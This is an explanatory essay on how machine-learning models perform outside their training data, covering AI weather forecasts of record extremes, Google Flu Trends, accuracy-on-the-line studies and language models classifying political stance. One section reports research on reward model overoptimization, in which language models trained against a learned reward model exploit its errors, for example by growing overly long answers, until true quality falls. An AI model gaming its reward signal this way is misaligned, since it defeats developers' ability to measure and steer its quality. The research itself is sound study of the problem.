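Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that when inputs have more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the training data. If so, even models that work well would be extrapolating all the time, and extrapolation could hardly explain why some models fail.

Their conclusion depends on counting a prediction as interpolation only if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For points drawn on paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training inputs.

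When data has many dimensions, the hull of the training set contains few new points. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will probably fall outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion. They also represented each image in a large collection by some of the numbers a trained network computes for it. With 10 of these numbers, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

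The result is even more extreme for a bag-of-words classifier that represents each text as a list of ones and zeros. If a weighted average of such lists has a 0 in some position, every list with any weight in the average must have a 0 there, and the same goes for a 1. So a text lies in the hull only if its list matches that of a training text. By this definition, Pang and colleagues' classifier was extrapolating on nearly every test review, and it still classified most of them correctly.

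The hull therefore can't explain why a model works on new reviews but fails on posts, since both lie outside it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that interpolation and extrapolation, defined this way, are poor indicators of performance, and they call for better geometrical definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that high-dimensional learning requires extrapolation in this sense even when the test data come from the training distribution. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), computing the hull becomes useless once there are more dimensions than observations.

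Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull may be the right test applied in the wrong space. Imagine training points at 0° and 90° on a circle and a test point at 45°. In the plane, the hull of the training points is the straight line segment between them, and the test point lies off it. If we describe each point by its angle instead, the hull runs from 0° to 90° and includes the test point.

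He looked for similar short descriptions inside networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The last hidden layer of each network represented each image as 128 numbers. He trained a second network to compress them and found that four or eight numbers were enough to preserve classification accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

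Balestriero and colleagues had objected to this kind of argument in advance. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the convex hull of the others, and compressed them with eight popular methods. The resulting plots did not preserve this property and suggested more interpolation than there was. The objection has less force against Bonnasse-Gahot, because he checked that the network could still perform its task from the compressed description, which therefore kept most of the information the network used.

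He also found that a test image's distance from the training images predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull. Models were more accurate on inputs close to their training data, and this was especially true of the better models. This supports the common belief that distance from the data matters, though only for fairly simple image classifiers.

Xu and colleagues define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, which also avoids the paradox. A new film review is then an ordinary case, while a post in a style that no reviewer would use is extrapolation. But a sample doesn't show where the support ends, so in practice people have to judge whether a new text is something the source could have produced.

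### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a cleaner test of extrapolation than text, because forecasts can be checked against the weather that follows, and decades of records show which events had no precedent. An AI weather model learns from past data to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, usually six hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast several days.

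Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet. The data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so the researchers deleted every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed 25% of the samples and nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three levels of the usual scale. For comparison, they made a training set of the same size by keeping the strong storms and removing other samples at random. In two further sets, they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin.

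They trained 25 copies of the model, five on each of these four sets and five on the full data. They tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that counted as Category 5 in ERA5, with pressures below 970 hPa.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| 25% removed at random, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
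| Strong storms removed from one basin | In that basin, all storms intensify and many fall well below 970 hPa |

When a forecast began from a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken, seemingly toward strengths found in that data. It scored about as well as the other models on ordinary global weather, and nothing in its forecasts showed that they were wrong.

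The reduced training data still included many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, which are common outside the tropics. These didn't help the model with strong tropical storms, probably because storms outside the tropics get their energy in a different way and have a different relation between pressure and wind. Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean was more useful. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the model trained without strong tropical storms from that region did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Whether a storm's whole pattern resembled something in the training data mattered more than whether one variable was in range.

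### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on a 100 km wide box around Dubai. The highest such total for that area in the training data of AI weather models was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

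Sun and colleagues argue that this apparent extrapolation was translocation, their term for learning from similar storms elsewhere. The training data for the Northern Hemisphere contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more. To test their explanation, they capped the rain in those other storms at 30 mm and trained GraphCast further on the altered data, leaving the data for Dubai unchanged. Its rain forecast for the Dubai storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still got the wind and pressure patterns right.

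The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to another, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate. Capping the rain withholds heavy rainfall from the model and also falsely teaches it that powerful storms produce no more than 30 mm. Deleting those storms and training from scratch, as in the cyclone study, would separate the two explanations, but Sun and colleagues found this too expensive.

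The five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 each brought more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm for them, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. So a model can also fail on rare events even when its training data includes similar ones. One cause is that networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, so their forecasts smooth out the small areas where the heaviest rain falls.

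### Record heat and the physical models

Physical weather models seem to have an advantage outside the historical range because they solve equations for the atmosphere that should hold in any weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with HRES, a high-resolution physical forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF. They defined a record as a value beyond anything seen at the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each grid point and time separately.

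Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

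Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was unfair. These AI models were trained to minimize squared error, so they estimate the average outcome, whereas HRES simulates a single possible outcome. Suppose the old record is 40°, and the best possible forecast gives a 70% chance of 35° and a 30% chance of 41°. The average is 36.8°, so a model that outputs averages will never forecast a record on such days. A perfect simulation, run once on each such day, will forecast a record 30% of the time, which is the right frequency.

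This explains why too few records were forecast, but not why HRES had smaller errors. On the days that did reach 41°, the averaging model is always wrong by 4.2°. The single simulation is exactly right on 30% of those days and wrong by 6° on the rest, which gives a root mean square error of 5.0°. Its average forecast for those days is 36.8°, the same as the averaging model's. In this simple case, then, the averaging model should have the lower error on records, and HRES should be just as biased. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about those days, or errors in common with the data used to score it, which come from the same physical model.

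The direct evidence from Wessel and colleagues is stronger than this argument. They compared two newer AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, which produce many possible outcomes for each day, with ECMWF's set of 50 physical simulations on land temperatures in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext2 improved on the physical forecasts by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%.

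Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every simulation from the physical model, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction, fitted to earlier forecasts, lowered the physical model's figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still had better Brier scores.

The result also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own analysis of the weather, which contained 795,818 records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 records appeared in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their lead, and the physical model was better at forecasting records three days ahead. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were again better at three days, by 10% and 7%.

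They say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. A record July temperature for London can be ordinary in Madrid, so a model that transfers what it has learned between regions could forecast many such records without extrapolating beyond the temperatures in its training data. The 2025 cyclone experiment tested a model on storms stronger than any tropical storm in its training data from any region, and the model failed, though the experiment tested only one fairly old model.

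Newer models still underestimate the strength of cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on 178 cyclones. On 41 storms from 2025, the best of them, FGN, forecast location better than ECMWF's physical simulations about 90% of the time. But FGN and an operational version of GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while the physical simulations stayed closer to the reference data. Both AI models were first trained on ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds, and later training on better data did not remove the bias.

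Adding the missing data seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both global weather data and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts made at least a day later. This suggests that some of the earlier errors came from poor records of strong storms, which is a simpler problem than having no such storms in the data.

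### Models that age

The laws of physics are the same every year, so an AI weather model can stay useful long after its training data end, but there is no such guarantee for a model of human behaviour. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated how many people had flu from how many searched for certain terms. Google had picked the terms from millions of candidates because their past frequency matched official figures on doctor visits.

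*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google had considered so many search terms that some matched the flu figures only because they were also popular in winter, such as those about high-school basketball. Its engineers removed the obvious cases, but the model still partly detected winter rather than flu. A revised version later overestimated flu, and in early 2013 its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure.

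Lazer and colleagues also found that projecting forward the official figures, which arrived about two weeks late, gave better estimates than Google's model. Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) found that using the latest official figure as the estimate for the current week beat Google Flu Trends. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the Utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates with data from the previous three weeks and removed much of the error. The corrected estimates also improved forecasts made from official data, so the searches did contain useful information, but the fixed formula for converting them into cases had gone out of date.

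Sentiment classifiers also become less accurate over time. In one of the LongEval shared tasks, a series of competitions that began in 2023, teams trained classifiers on tweets from one period, and organizers tested them on tweets from the same period and from later ones. The classifiers generally scored lower on the later tweets.

The word-weight model shows two ways this can happen. Suppose that each year 5% of the words that carry sentiment give way to new ones that the model doesn't know. After five years, 77% of them remain. A post that would once have had a sum of 2.0 now has one of about 1.55 on average, and its probability of "positive" drops from 0.88 to 0.82. The model becomes less certain but usually still picks the right label. A familiar word that changes its role does more damage. If a party adopts an opponent's insult as its own slogan, the model will confidently count the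 party's supporters as critics. An analyst who only tracked the share of unknown words would catch the first change and miss the second. (Alarms for such drift belong with the methods for detecting a shift without labels.)

### When using a model changes the data

Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google itself had caused part of the error. The company kept changing its search service, for example by suggesting related searches. This probably led more people to search for the terms that the flu model counted, even though the number of sick people had not changed.

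Economists know a more general form of this problem from Robert Lucas, who argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a relation estimated from past data can break down when a government bases its policy on it. The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Take an invented economy in which

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. For decades people have expected inflation of 2%. The data then show unemployment of 4% when inflation is 4%, and 4.5% when it is 3%, so a model trained on them finds that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. A government that uses the model to choose permanent inflation of 6% will expect unemployment of 3%. At first it may get it. But once people expect 6% inflation, the last term is zero and unemployment returns to 5%.

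More data from the old period would not have revealed the mistake, because expected inflation never varied in it. The experiments of Xu and colleagues also had a constant input, but here the model's own user caused the input to change. The same could happen to a sentiment model. If a social network hides posts that the model scores as hostile, people who want readers will learn to write hostile posts in friendly words, and the link between words and hostility will weaken because the network relied on it.

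### Reward models

Language model developers often cause this kind of shift on purpose. To train a language model to give answers people like, they first collect pairs of answers and ask people which is better. A reward model learns from these choices to score any answer. The developers then train the language model to get high scores. As training goes on, the language model's answers become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model has to score answers further from its training data.

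In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured what happens when answers are optimized against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used one reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models on those labels. They then optimized answers against the trained models and scored the results with the gold model. They tested both reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the learned reward model scores highest. With both methods, too much optimization eventually lowered the gold score.

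They related the gold score to the distance that the language model had moved from its starting point. If K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and d is its square root, the change in the gold score under reinforcement learning is approximately

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β. So whatever the constants are, all the improvement is gone by the time d is e times, or about 2.7 times, its value at the peak. In terms of K, this is about 7.4 times. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at K = 7.4 and is back where it started at K = 55.

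Random mistakes in the reward model wouldn't produce this fall. If each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then picking higher-scoring answers still raises true quality, on average half as fast as the score. For true quality to fall, the errors must get worse in the direction that training pushes the answers. Length is a plausible example. If people compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one, a reward model that extrapolates this preference will give its highest scores to answers of 2,000 words, which people would find too long.

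Some newer methods train no separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline with these methods. The formula for R(d) also fitted them well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature involved.

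The problem was still open in 2026, when *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treated it as a long-standing concern and noted that Gao and colleagues had found no clear law for how the constants depend on the number of labelled comparisons. Without such a law, developers can't calculate in advance how many comparisons would make a given amount of training safe. They can have people compare the language model's newer answers and retrain the reward model on the results, so that its training data changes along with the answers it has to score.

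In both experiments, some of the measured decline could come from the gold model and GPT-4 failing to evaluate unfamiliar answers correctly, since their training data was also limited. Only human judgments of the late answers could rule this out, and Gao and colleagues had found those labels too expensive to collect.

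## The view that broad training removes the problem

Most of the failures described so far involved a model whose training data left something out. The film-review model had no weight for "repeal", and the cyclone model's training data had no strong tropical storms. If gaps in the data cause the failures, the obvious remedy is to train on so much varied material that few gaps remain. Developers of large language models have more or less done this. A model pretrained on much of the web has processed film reviews, campaign posts, parliamentary debates and arguments about who is corrupt, so few user inputs are unlike anything in its training data.

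Broad training also addresses a problem in domain adaptation, because text from both domains can show a model how to treat "corrupt" in a post about a law, which labelled reviews alone don't. Unlike the film-review model, a language model takes instructions along with the text, so a user can name the law and ask whether the post's author supports repealing it.

The gains that Chen and colleagues got from switching to RoBERTa, and Volf and Simko from training on more datasets, already point this way.

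### Pretrained models on unfamiliar reviews

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). They compared pretrained transformers (the type of neural network behind BERT, RoBERTa and today's language models) with older methods on seven datasets, arranged so that the training and test texts came from different sources.

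One pair of sources was short film reviews by experts and full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The table gives accuracy in percent. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text word by word, here starting from ready-made numerical representations of word meanings.

| Model | Full-length reviews, trained on full-length | Full-length reviews, trained on short | Short reviews, trained on short | Short reviews, trained on full-length |
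|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 73.9 | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| LSTM | 89.9 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 63.7 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

RoBERTa trained on one kind of review and tested on another scored higher than every older method trained on the kind it was tested on. Restaurant reviews gave similar results. BERT Base trained on reviews of American restaurants scored 90.8% on American restaurants and 91.0% to 92.0% on Chinese, Italian and Japanese ones, while the bag-of-words model scored 3 to 5.4 points lower on the other cuisines than on American.

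These shifts are small, though. The study's most extreme sentiment shift was between categories of Amazon products, where BERT predicted each review's star rating. It did well when trained on reviews of men's clothing and tested on women's, but poorly when Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on baby clothes and tested it on music. Even that shift is much smaller than one from film reviews to posts about a law.

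It isn't clear why pretraining helped. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and did better than GloVe, a set of word representations built from about 840 billion. Larger versions of BERT didn't have smaller drops. RoBERTa did better than BERT Large, and one of the main differences is that RoBERTa had more pretraining data. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that variety in the data matters, and perhaps also the pretraining method, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the text.

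### Accuracy on the line

Perhaps pretrained models do better in new domains only because they are better everywhere. Judging this requires knowing how accuracy in the source domain normally relates to accuracy in the target domain. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured this relationship in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 models, nearly all image classifiers. They trained many models on the same source data, tested each on both domains, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

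The points usually lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested on a later imitation of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite pictures and were tested on pictures from later years, it explained 98.4%. Older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours lay on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, on more source data or with different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

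The line is only straight after a change of scale. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. Then

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

where a and b depend on the two domains but not on the model. In an invented case with a = 0.41 and b = 0, a sentiment model that gets 90% of film reviews right should get 70% of political posts right. At 95% on reviews, the expected figure for posts is 75%, and at 99% it is 83%. Better models do better on posts, but a large gap remains.

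Miller and colleagues use a simple model of the data to show why such a line might appear. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted inputs, and its scores for the two classes follow bell curves centred at m and −m, each with standard deviation s. Its accuracy is Φ(m/s). Now let the shift shrink m to αm and widen s to γs. The new accuracy is Φ(αm/(γs)), so the shift multiplies every classifier's accuracy on the Φ⁻¹ scale by the same factor, α/γ.

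The shift may also push the class centres in a random direction. With thousands of input dimensions, a random direction has very little overlap with the weights of any one classifier, so the push hardly changes the accuracies. This step fails if the direction is not random relative to the weights, for example if an adversary picked it after looking at the models.

The line is a much stronger regularity than domain adaptation theory predicts. Ben-David and colleagues' inequality limits how much worse a model can do on the target but permits almost any pattern within that limit. In these experiments, target accuracy was well below source accuracy and almost exactly predictable from it. An analyst who knew that reviews and posts had such a line could choose between models by testing them on reviews alone. But finding a and b takes labelled posts, so an analyst who has none can't use the line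 to predict the chosen model's accuracy on posts.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the line as a baseline. They define a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the target minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

ρ = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

where β is the line fitted to ordinary models. The table applies this to three invented models that all get 78% of political posts right, using the invented line above.

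| Accuracy on reviews | Expected on posts | Actual on posts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| 95% | 75% | 78% | 3 points |
| 99% | 83% | 78% | −5 points |

For someone who needs to label posts today, the three models are equally good. Effective robustness is useful for judging training methods because it separates those that deal with the shift from those that only produce better classifiers. However, it can mislead when used alone. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by 8.5 points.

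"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" examined 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Most methods meant to increase robustness had no effect on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several of them, and the gains were small. On a remade test set for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the best of these models had effective robustness (accuracy above the level expected from their original test scores) of 1.1 to 2.1 points. Another model, trained on 300 million images, had −0.23. These are old image models, and the gains from broad data may be larger now, but the result shows that a huge training set doesn't guarantee robustness.

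Miller and colleagues found the same unevenness when they fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. On the small photographs and the satellite pictures, the pretrained networks were more accurate in both domains but stayed on the old line, so their effective robustness was about zero. On pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues guess that this is because ImageNet's photographs show objects from many angles, which would help with an unfamiliar camera view, whereas satellite pictures are all taken from above. If so, broad data raises effective robustness when it includes the kind of variation that separates the two domains.

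That condition is encouraging for the film-review case, because the web contains a lot of political argument. The figures from Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a real gain for text. After training on full-length film reviews, BERT Base was only 0.8 points more accurate than one of the older networks on full-length reviews, but 4.6 points more accurate on short ones.

### Where the line breaks

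Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data in one of the shifts they tested. The models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Neither averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread.

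Adding random noise to photographs also weakened the pattern when the noise was equally strong in every direction. The line then explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 93% when the noise had the same correlations as the photographs. This agrees with the theory, which requires the spread of the data to grow by the same factor in every direction.

The relation between source and target accuracy can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can make models with higher source accuracy less accurate on other distributions, and that shortcuts can contribute to this. The invented classifiers of texts about the politician Moreau are an extreme case. The rule that used only the name beat the model that ignored it in the source, but would do much worse in a target where the name predicts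 nothing. Such a shift is not random relative to the weights, because it removes a heavily weighted cue.

On real political tweets about Kavanaugh, the support vector machine trained on tone was far better than VADER at detecting tone but no better at detecting stance. When a label's meaning changes, improvement on the old label may bring almost no improvement on the new one.

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion piece in *PLOS Biology* about image classification models, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that most, if not all, current measures of how well a model transfers are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses. Their main example is an earlier study of a network trained on over 3 million camera-trap images from 18 projects across the United States. The network was about 97% accurate within its training domain, but its accuracy fell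 to as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region.

The 36% is the worst result and isn't typical. The 3 million images all came from camera traps, so this is a failure of a large dataset more than of a broad one. The article is right that users shouldn't expect to get the published accuracy, and Miller and colleagues' models lost accuracy too. The two groups disagree on whether the published figure identifies the better model. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite a study of bird flocks in which the models with the best standard scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked them by hand. Miller and colleagues found the ranking reliable for many shifts, though not for the new hospital. The ranking therefore needs checking, and O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend tools that let users run a published model on their own labelled images before relying on it.

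### Language models on new kinds of text

Researchers have found similar lines for text. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) compared accuracy on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages, with average accuracy on 15 other question sets. Many models of different designs and sizes followed the same trend.

In the same study, large GPT-type models became less robust as researchers fine-tuned them on more task data. Miller and colleagues mention parallel work on image classifiers, where fine-tuning raised accuracy but lowered effective robustness. An analyst who fine-tunes a broad model on film reviews and applies it to posts may therefore lose part of the benefit of the broad training.

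*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) covers 19 models fine-tuned for four types of classification task, and concludes that sentiment classification offers less room for breakthroughs in robustness than other tasks do. Harder tests still exposed large weaknesses in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Among models that were at least 85% accurate at this on data similar to their training data, none reached 85% on several sets of examples that researchers had built to be difficult.

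*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder collection of tests called BOSS, which has five tasks, including sentiment analysis and toxic language detection. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large, varied home dataset and three others from different sources. For sentiment analysis, the home dataset is Amazon reviews, and one of the others is DynaSent, whose makers deliberately collected sentences that existing sentiment models would probably get wrong.

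Yuan and colleagues compared small models fine-tuned on the home data with large language models, which can also do a task from a few worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning). The small models did significantly better on the home data, but large language models with in-context learning did better on the unfamiliar data, as the broad-training view predicts. Both kinds still had trouble with the tasks. The language models were from 2023, so their scores don't show what current ones can do.

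A low score on a set like DynaSent is also hard to interpret, because its sentences are both unfamiliar and unusually difficult. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) criticises earlier benchmarks for using artificial or deliberately hard examples that may not represent natural settings. Its own benchmark uses shifts that occur in practice, such as changes of topic, and has enough labelled data to train and test models in every domain. This allows a fairer comparison between models trained on different domains and tested on the same one. If a model trained on posts gets only 75% of posts right, and a model trained on reviews gets 73% of them right, the second model has lost just two points to the shift.

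### Stance towards Biden and Trump

In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard tested language models on political text. They collected 20,442 tweets about Joe Biden or Donald Trump by members of the US Congress, from September 2020 to January 2021. They labelled each tweet by party, assuming that Democrats support Biden and oppose Trump and that Republicans do the reverse. To check this assumption, they scored 200 of the tweets by hand, and the hand scores correlated at 0.87 with the party labels.

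They also took tweets by ordinary users from the same months. Two people scored each tweet from −1 to 1 for its stance towards each candidate it mentioned. The test set had 250 tweets about Biden alone, 250 about Trump alone and 126 about both. Another 500 tweets were available for tuning the models.

The six methods were two lexicons (VADER and EmoLex), two fine-tuned models (SiEBERT and a version of DeBERTa), and two language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o). The main measure was the correlation between a method's scores and the benchmark. As a rough guide, if yes and no labels were equally common and a method made the same share of mistakes on each, a correlation of 0.80 would mean that 90% of its labels were right, and 0.20 would mean 60%. The table gives some of the results before any tuning.

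| Tweets | Method | Correlation with benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, about Biden | VADER | 0.19 |
| Congress, about Biden | GPT-4o | 0.80 |
| Congress, about Trump | EmoLex | 0.29 |
| Congress, about Trump | GPT-4o | 0.89 |
| Users, Biden only | SiEBERT | 0.54 |
| Users, stance on Biden in tweets about both | VADER | −0.10 |
| Users, overall | GPT-4o | 0.78 |

SiEBERT's training was broad in one sense, since its developers fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on sentiment datasets from 217 academic publications. It still didn't classify stance well, because the training labels were about sentiment. GPT-4o also did relatively poorly when the prompt asked for sentiment instead of stance.

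GPT-4o's 0.89 is as high as this benchmark can usefully measure. If hand scores agree with party at only 0.87, a method that measured stance perfectly would also get about 0.87, and a higher figure could mean that the method detects the author's party from other signs. The users' tweets are the better test because they have hand scores.

Griswold and colleagues then tried to improve the language models with better prompts and with tuning. The prompts either gave four scored tweets as examples or asked the model to explain its score and then try again. The tuning used scored tweets about the same candidate, 200 of them for the users' tweets. Tuning gave the highest correlations throughout, but its lead over the better prompts was often too small to be statistically significant for GPT-4o. The lead was clearer for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This suggests that a better general model has less need of special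 training.

After tuning on the users' tweets, SiEBERT and DeBERTa did worse on the Congress tweets than with no tuning, although the candidates, months and website were the same. The two sets also had different kinds of label, so the drop isn't purely an effect of the change in who wrote the tweets. The GPT models improved moderately after the same tuning. This is limited evidence that broad pretraining makes a model less sensitive to the choice of tuning data.

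GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are old, and current models may well do better. The study also covers only two politicians, both extremely famous and from the same country. With the explain-first prompt, GPT-4o's correlation on the Congress tweets was 0.88 for Trump and 0.80 for Biden, a difference that Griswold and colleagues suggest may reflect the models' training data. If GPT-4o does somewhat worse on Biden than on Trump, it could do much worse on a regional minister in a small country.

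### Political terms across cultures

Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that language models' training is less broad than it looks, because English and the institutions and habits of a few countries dominate it. He distinguishes three things a model must get right: the literal meaning of a text, the local conventions of political speech, and the political concepts themselves. He thinks models are usually good at translation, can sometimes imitate local conventions, and are far less reliable with concepts.

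One of Zaghouani's examples comes from Schaffer's fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal. Their word *demokaraasi* looks like "democracy" but refers more to collective security and solidarity than to the choice between candidates. Another is the Arabic term *shura*, or consultation, which involves religious and communal authority in a way that "deliberation" does not in Western political theory. Zaghouani expects a stance model trained on English parliamentary debates to misjudge the purpose of arguments based on *shura*.

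His position paper relies on earlier research in linguistics and political science, so it gives reasons to expect errors but doesn't measure how many a current model makes. But the mechanism is plausible. Suppose a political term has one meaning in 95% of the training texts that use it and another in 5%. For a short post from those texts with no other clues, the best guess is the common meaning. If all of an analyst's posts come from the community that uses the rare meaning, that guess is wrong every time, even though the broad training data included both meanings.

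Stating in the prompt where the posts come from and how their writers use the term can help the model choose the rare meaning. Zaghouani recommends combining a multilingual model with smaller collections of local text and involving people from the community in defining the labels. He also warns that looking up local documents while the model runs can introduce new biases if the documents cover only part of the community.

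### When the test was in the training data

A test of broad training needs texts the model hasn't processed before, and such texts are hard to find for a model trained on much of the web. If the training data included the test texts and their labels, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce labels it has memorised.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 posts, 300 were in the training data with their labels. A model that gets all 300 right and 75% of the other 700 scores 82.5% on the test, but it will score 75% on an analyst's new posts.

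Film reviews are an especially poor test because the web pages used to train a model could include the reviews together with their star ratings. Companies may also train later versions of a model on what users typed into earlier ones, which *Stay Tuned* mentions as another source of leaks. A researcher who tests a model through a public website could therefore be adding the test to later training data.

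The hand-scored tweets in *Stay Tuned* are better protected against contamination. The tweets were years old when the researchers ran GPT-4o, so some may have been in its training data, but the researchers produced the scores themselves, and the model could hardly have memorised them. This is a reason to take the 0.78 fairly seriously. Contamination also can't easily explain why the model did better when asked about stance than when asked about sentiment. But Griswold and colleagues have since put their data in a public archive, so the same tweets are a weaker test for any model trained afterwards.

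A defender of broad training could reply that the model is meant to be familiar with the test texts, because a model trained on nearly everything will rarely meet anything unfamiliar. This holds for knowledge that carries over to new texts, such as what people mean by a slogan, but not for memorised labels, because an analyst's new posts have no labels to remember. Researchers can tell whether a model relies on such knowledge or on memorised labels by testing it on texts that appeared after its training ended, which they label themselves and whose labels they keep private.

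### What is outside the distribution of the web

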